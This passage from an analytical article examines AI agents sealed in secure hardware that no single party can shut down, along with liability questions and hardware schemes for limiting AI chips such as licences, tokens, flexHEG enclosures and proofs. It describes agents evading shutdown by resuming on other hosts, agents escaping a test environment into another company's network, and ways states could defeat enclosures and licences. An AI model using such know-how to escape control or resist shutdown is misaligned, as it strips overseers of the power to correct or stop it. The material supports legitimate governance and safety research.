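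Others worried about hidden back doors, or about a single company that can edit or censor the system. One wanted an agent to carry out a group's policy so that nobody had to get up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction. These reasons are sensible, because an agent that manages other people's money is safer if its developer can't secretly empty the wallet, and voters in a DAO benefit if they can see that the agent followed their decision.

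The sample can't show how common any of these views are. Hu and colleagues recruited participants by emailing known developers and through referrals, and acknowledge that this favours people with similar backgrounds. They spoke mainly to builders and early promoters, and left other groups affected by the agents for future work.

### A seal against correction

The same interviews contain the strongest evidence against sealing agents completely. A developer at a cloud provider said it is very difficult to have an off switch in an enclave unless someone deliberately builds one in. But an off switch gives a human the kind of control that the enclave was supposed to remove. The developer added that it is hard to prove an agent has stopped for good, because someone might restart it elsewhere. The creator of a social app reported that agents had published material that broke its community's norms,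 and that nobody could delete it. Hu and colleagues found that builders had not foreseen many of these problems before launching their agents.

Hu and Rong ask who can decisively intervene when an agent has to stop or change, and they call an agent sovereign to the extent that no single party can. They examine the layers that such an agent depends on, from internet cables and blockchains to the enclave itself. A cable company can't read encrypted traffic, a blockchain's operators process every valid transaction, and the owner of a machine can't see inside the enclave on it. Hu and Rong conclude that accountability "systematically evaporates", because each of these parties can reasonably say that someone else is responsible for the agent's behaviour, and the agent itself is not a legal person.

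That conclusion fits a fully decentralised agent better than the agents people have described so far. It also conflates the power to inspect an enclave with the power to switch it off, which a machine's owner still has, as TEE_HEE's creators did. An agent that can resume on somebody else's machine is harder to stop, because no single host can shut it down for good. Even then, the key service, the model company and whoever pays the bills may be able to end it. Hu and Rong themselves class Truth Terminal as only partly sovereign, since Twitter could have suspended its account.

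The essay in Hyperdimensional makes a similar distinction using an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and entered the network of another AI company, Hugging Face, without any human's knowledge. Those agents were out of control but not sovereign, because they were still running on OpenAI's computers and somebody could have switched them off. The essay predicts that this will not always be true, and says its writer has met well-funded people who intend to release self-sustaining agents deliberately.

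### Middle courses and what they cost

Most published proposals fall between total control and none. Even Ritual, which wants agents to keep their own keys and money, writes that "a measured system that cannot be deprecated is not a secure system". It wants a network to be able to withdraw approval from faulty or compromised programs. The question is then who should have this power and under what conditions.

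A time limit, like TEE_HEE's seven days, is the simplest answer. During that week, followers know that the creators can't post as the agent, and afterwards the creators can repair or replace it. But if the agent starts insulting people on the second day, the creators can only switch it off or wait. Once the week is over, the proof no longer holds, because people have the password again.

When several people share the right to update an agent, no one of them can take it over alone. The creator of the social app suggested a group of counsellors who could jointly approve an upgrade or freeze the agent. A group acts more slowly than a single administrator, which matters if the agent is losing money quickly. It also protects users only if its members don't collude and no one developer secretly holds most of the keys.

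A fail-safe can follow a rule instead of a person's decision. A Spore.fun developer told Hu and colleagues that the server stops running an agent whose market value has fallen for two weeks. Hu and Rong describe Spore.fun as nearly as sovereign as an agent system can be, with developers unable to end an agent once it is running. Both accounts could be right if the developers fixed the rule in advance and can't trigger it themselves. But a falling price shows that an agent is unpopular, not that it is harmful, so the rule, like a tamper sensor, can miss a real threat or act when there is none. A popular agent that swindles people would survive, and someone who wanted to kill an honest agent could try to push its price down.

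Owners can also limit what an agent may do instead of how long it runs. *Using TEEs for Social* (2024) describes an enclave that, in October 2024, let a member of an online community post from the account of Bobu, a character from a collection of digital art. The enclave allowed at most one post, although Twitter's permission had no such limit. Acharya applies the idea to payments. The owner signs a statement such as "up to three units at $100 each from this seller before this date", and a smart contract holding the money rejects any other payment. The owner can cancel the permission at any time.

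Acharya's arrangement also keeps the spending tally on a blockchain, so the host can't roll it back. But the agent can still waste money within the limits, and every purchase that the owner didn't anticipate has to wait for approval. Acharya argued for the design's security but did not test it against attackers. The design also removes the independence that many builders want, since the agent has an owner again.

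### Who answers for the damage

Courts currently look for a person or company behind the software. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a judge let a product liability claim proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. Finding someone to hold liable is harder if an agent has changed itself for years and its developer has disappeared. Qu and colleagues consider giving such agents a limited legal status, so that a court could fine them or require insurance. They warn that developers might use this to shift blame onto an agent that has no money. They therefore prefer to allow the agent's funds to be seized while keeping some liability for people who helped deploy it or profited from it.

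Seizing the funds may be difficult, since they also say that the blockchain's own rules give nobody a way to disable a cryptocurrency wallet. A court would probably have to act through the exchanges and computing companies that the agent deals with. Hyperdimensional proposes permanent identifiers for agents, so that businesses can trace an agent to a responsible person or, if there is none, refuse to serve it once it has committed crimes. The essay opposes a general ban because a ban might push law-abiding agents into crime, as it says drug prohibition did with people. The comparison with drug prohibition is an analogy, not evidence about AI agents, and the essay concedes that nobody is close to building the identity system.

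Liability rules also affect how developers design agents. One developer told Hu and colleagues that his team remained legally responsible for an agent's actions because the team could keep it running or stop it, even though somebody else had launched the agent's cryptocurrency. If responsibility follows control, a developer can try to escape it by giving up the ability to stop the agent. Qu and colleagues would reduce this incentive by holding people liable especially when they leave out safeguards that the law requires.

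## Could sealed hardware enforce limits on AI systems?

Sealed hardware, which a developer can use to give up the power to stop an agent, could also help a government make sure that somebody always keeps that power. The seal would then protect rules that people have set from both the AI and whoever runs it.

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes limiting AI systems with "provable contracts". These are precisely written rules inside secure hardware, which allows an action only after checking that the rule's conditions hold. Smart contracts do this for payments on a blockchain, and the paper would extend the idea to physical equipment such as drones, chip factories and DNA synthesis machines. A synthesis machine would not start without a valid signature or a proof that the order was safe. If its sensors detected an attack, the hardware would erase its keys and could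 approve nothing further. Some equipment might also blow a fuse to disable itself, or destroy dangerous biological samples.

Proponents want hardware to do the checking because an advanced AI might persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who guard dangerous equipment. Because the rules sometimes have to change, a "meta-contract" would specify how to change them. If it called for a vote, for instance, an AI could still try to persuade the voters.

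In the full version of the scheme, software comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a specification, and the hardware checks the proof before running the software. Such proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check, and Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker of only 300 lines. People could then let an untrusted AI write both the software and the proof, as long as they trusted the specification and the checker. This step looks more plausible now because AI systems have become much better at writing machine-checked proofs since 2023. Writing the specification is harder, because nobody has a formula for "don't harm humans". Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that most verified software will not consist of neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify, so the full scheme does not fit today's language models as they are.

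### Expiry, place, tokens and a stop signal

Tegmark and Omohundro also list four simpler limits that require no proof about how the AI behaves. The hardware only has to check a time, a position or a signature.

The simplest limit is an expiry date, after which the hardware will not run the program. Like Wilhelm's shopping agent, this relies on a sealed clock that the operator can't turn back. An ordinary computer could still run a copy of the program after that date, so the limit holds only if the program can't leave the sealed hardware in usable form.

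To restrict an AI system to a permitted area, the hardware needs a position sensor inside the seal. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest GPS, but a dishonest operator can fool GPS more easily than a method that times the hardware's replies to landmarks.

The third limit makes chips depend on a steady supply of tokens, an idea they credit to Anthony Aguirre. A chip stops working when its tokens run out, so a regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them to its chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe a closely related scheme called offline licensing. A licence is a signed file that allows one particular chip a certain amount of work. A meter in the chip counts the work, for example in clock cycles, and the chip slows down or stops when it has used up the allowance. Licences are numbered, and the chip rejects any licence that isn't numbered higher than the last one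 it used. The chip has to store its identity, the regulator's public key and the last licence number in memory that the operator can't alter or roll back.

If tokens also expire quickly, the regulator can soon stop every chip that depends on them by no longer issuing them. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to breeding dangerous bacteria that need a rare chemical and die if they escape the laboratory. An operator or an AI could block a message ordering a chip to stop, but blocking messages doesn't help when the chip needs new ones to continue. Tokens that last a day let an AI continue for up to a day after the regulator acts, but if they last only an hour, an hour's breakdown at the regulator stops every system that depends on it.

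These limits control when, where and how much an AI runs, but an AI with valid tokens can still do harm. They also depend entirely on the hardware being secure. Tegmark and Omohundro gave Apple's Secure Enclave and Intel's SGX as examples of existing secure hardware, and two years later researchers forged SGX reports.

### A guard beside each AI chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would apply similar ideas to the chips that train and run AI. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe two components in *Part II*, the technical part of a study for the British research agency ARIA. A guarantee processor monitors the AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. For example, the processor could certify that a company had kept to a limit on training without revealing anything else about the model.

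The kind of enclosure needed depends on what the rules are for. If a country only has to show what its chips have done, a tamper-evident enclosure may be enough, because inspectors can look for damage. If it has to commit to future limits, the enclosure must disable the chip before an intruder can remove the guard. Otherwise the country could sign a treaty and later open the enclosures to escape the limits.

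Checking the work on a separate processor has advantages over building the checks into the AI chip. A separate processor can be small and simple, and its makers can publish its design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. An enclosure could even contain three processors from different manufacturers, which would vote when they disagreed.

Petrie and Aarne would place the guarantee processor where all data entering or leaving the AI chip must pass through it. A single chip mostly multiplies matrices, whatever the purpose, so observing its work reveals little. The traffic between chips shows how many are working together and on what. The processor could also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips could read it, which would limit the size of a cluster. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part to adapt, since outside companies could replace it without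 redesigning the AI chip.

"Flexible" refers to the rules, which can change if the agreed parties sign the update. An operator might not install a stricter rule, so each chip would also need periodic licences that specify the oldest acceptable version of the rules. If licences last three months, an operator can delay an update for up to three months.

### Heat, cables and repairs

The sealed modules that banks use are small and fairly cool, but one NVIDIA B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. A sealed enclosure for such chips has to let this heat out without giving an attacker a way in. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal foam with no straight path to the inside, and using a radio sensor to check the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, the coolant could stay inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second circuit outside. They present these as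 design options, without test results.

Fast connections are a problem because an intruder could read or alter any data that leaves the enclosure, so it has to be encrypted. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring GPUs. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte, and compare the total with the chip's capacity of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second:

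900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4%

Encrypting the slower link to the rest of the server would need only about 0.5%, but encrypting the traffic to the chip's own memory would need about 11%, which is a good reason to keep that memory inside the enclosure. Dedicated encryption circuits, already common in network cards, could do this work instead of the AI chip, but they would have to be much faster than most existing ones.

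A larger enclosure needs fewer encrypted links and is easier to design, but it's harder to keep running. At Avellar and Grunewald's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have a 28% chance of losing at least one within a year. Large training runs also stop for lesser faults. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 GPUs had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Technicians can't open a sealed rack for every repair, so Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips. Spares are easier to use in NVIDIA's racks, where chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between the others.

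The alarm also needs a battery, as it does in a bank's module. An enclosure that acts as a key, like the copper foil, would need no battery but is less suitable here. Destroying the key stops the chip only if the chip needs something that the key encrypts, such as its firmware. A single employee of the chipmaker could leak the firmware, which might revive every disabled chip.

### The price of a false alarm

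A false alarm might destroy an AI chip under flexHEG, whereas a bank whose module raises a false alarm reloads its keys. Petrie and Aarne list several ways an enclosure could destroy the chip, including applying an excessive voltage and igniting a thin layer of material that burns intensely.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms add up across thousands of chips. Suppose a company has 10,000 enclosures with eight chips each, and each enclosure raises a false alarm once in a hundred years on average. The company would have about 100 false alarms a year. If each one destroyed all eight chips, at $30,000 a chip, the company would lose $24 million worth of chips a year, and about 3% of its chips over their three-year working life. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that the whole system should typically add no more than 1 or 2% to costs, although they would accept 5% to satisfy regulations.

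Erasing the key that a chip needs to start would be a cheaper response, since someone could restore the key later. But anyone who can restore it after a false alarm can also restore it after a real attack, so the job would need inspectors whom both sides trusted. The chips would stand idle until the inspectors arrived.

### How ready is the hardware?

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024, released more widely in 2025), Scher and Thiergart rated many possible tools. A "high" rating means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the tool needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. The time estimates cover both design and introduction.

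| Tool | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident AI chips | High | 1–5 years |
| AI chips that destroy themselves when someone tampers with them | Medium | 1–5 years |
| FlexHEG | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Licences enforced by firmware on current chips | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Locating chips by timing their replies | High | 2–4 years |

Scher and Thiergart say they made these estimates quickly and have low confidence in them. They assumed political determination like that in the United States after 11 September 2001, and called their assumptions very optimistic. The years therefore count from the start of a determined programme, not from the date of the report.

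Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEG to existing chips would take 2 to 4 years if it fits easily. Building it into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, made up of 1 to 4 years to change the designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 for older chips to stop mattering at the frontier. Their goal was large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres planned for 2025 to 2030. The projects in their plan add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts and testing them against attackers. An early prototype monitors a chip's power use, but the plan requires much more than that.

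In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concluded that the security features of current and next-generation chips were unlikely to be robust. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's enclave and secure-boot technologies. Chipmakers have commercial reasons to put speed before security, and they can't repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They conceded that existing features might turn out to be good enough, but the TEE.fail attack, published three months after their paper, makes this less likely.

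Current chips therefore aren't good enough when the operator is a hostile state. Scher and Thiergart also think that firmware licences on these chips are very unlikely to withstand attacks by a state. The chips may be adequate within one country, where a company would have trouble hiding a large effort to defeat them.

Governments that needed an agreement soon would have to rely more on people. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify an agreement, of which three are technical and the others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Scher and Thiergart add inspections and cameras in data centres. They point out that operators could unplug the chips in an emergency and let inspectors confirm it.

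### Can anyone prove that an enclosure is secure?

Tegmark and Omohundro's case for proof starts from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, which implies that if a safety property has no proof, there is some way to violate it. They expect a sufficiently capable AI to find that way, but no AI, however capable, can violate a property that has a proof.

A proof holds only for the system it describes. Physical attacks often use something the description left out, such as the faint light that revealed the ProASIC3's keys. A factory can also add a weakness that isn't in the design. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a chip with a hidden capacitor that a rare instruction charges until it opens a back door. They accept that no one has yet built a rigorous way to prove things about hardware, and that it would have to limit the difference between a device and its description. Ideally, they want proof that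 the sensors detect every physically possible attack. Published tests of enclosures fall far short of this, since they measure how often a design detects a needle or drill of a certain size.

Petrie and Aarne reply that a flexHEG system can be imperfect as long as it makes cheating not worthwhile for most parties, with inspections and intelligence as a second check. That is a reasonable standard for a treaty, but it falls short of Tegmark and Omohundro's main promise, that a superintelligent AI could not break the rules.

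### A state with time and laboratories

A state that owns the chips can study them for as long as it likes. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably break the best current enclosures, but say that the cost per enclosure is hard to estimate. That cost matters because opening one enclosure may be enough to steal a secret, but evading a limit on training could require opening thousands.

Suppose a state needs 10,000 unrestricted chips and has 20 teams that can each open one enclosure a week without destroying the contents. The work takes about 63 weeks if each enclosure holds eight chips, but only seven if each holds 72. Larger enclosures are easier to introduce, but they would give the state its chips much sooner.

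Tamper evidence deters a state that wants to stay in the treaty and cheat secretly, since inspectors might find the damage, but it does nothing against a state that has decided to leave openly. Only an enclosure that disables the chips when someone tampers with them would help against that state, and it would have to withstand a large national effort. O'Gara and colleagues note that electron microscopes and focused ion beams are getting cheaper. They suggest that replacing chips every few years and using several different designs would keep one successful attack from working on all chips for long.

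Advanced AI could make such attacks much easier. Scher and Thiergart compare today's most capable state operations, which might involve 1,000 people for years, with future ones that could use 100,000 AI systems as good as human experts. Chips can receive new software in days, but a weak enclosure has to be physically replaced. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to design verification now that would withstand superintelligent AI, but provable contracts are meant to withstand it.

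### Sabotage and the power of the signers

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that hardware that can disable itself is a tempting target. A rival state might use a hidden flaw to trigger the tamper response on many devices. Petrie and Aarne point out that states might help design and build the devices that monitor them, and so could add weaknesses that are hard to find. They compare the possible sabotage to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges.

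Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, public design for such monitoring devices, and that each be able to take apart a random sample to look for additions. The devices would have no internet connection, so no one could send a command to many of them at once. For licences, Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a country's own chips approve its requests while the other side only watches. This would prevent anyone abroad from switching off the country's AI, but also from enforcing the agreement.

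Even without sabotage, whoever signs the rules and licences gains a great deal of power, which a government could use to suppress legitimate work or spy on companies. O'Gara and colleagues cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a back door for reading private communications. Worries about privacy and about flaws in the chip kept it from being widely adopted. O'Gara and colleagues would therefore limit monitoring to large systems of high-performance chips. They also note that a central authority would attract attackers who wanted to use its powers.

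The FlexHEG proposal would require several parties to sign any change, so that no single government could rewrite the rules. It also describes a basic set of permissions that would always let a chip run at reduced speed and that no later update could remove. This would protect users from a hostile majority of signers, but nobody could fix a security flaw in those permissions without the users' cooperation.
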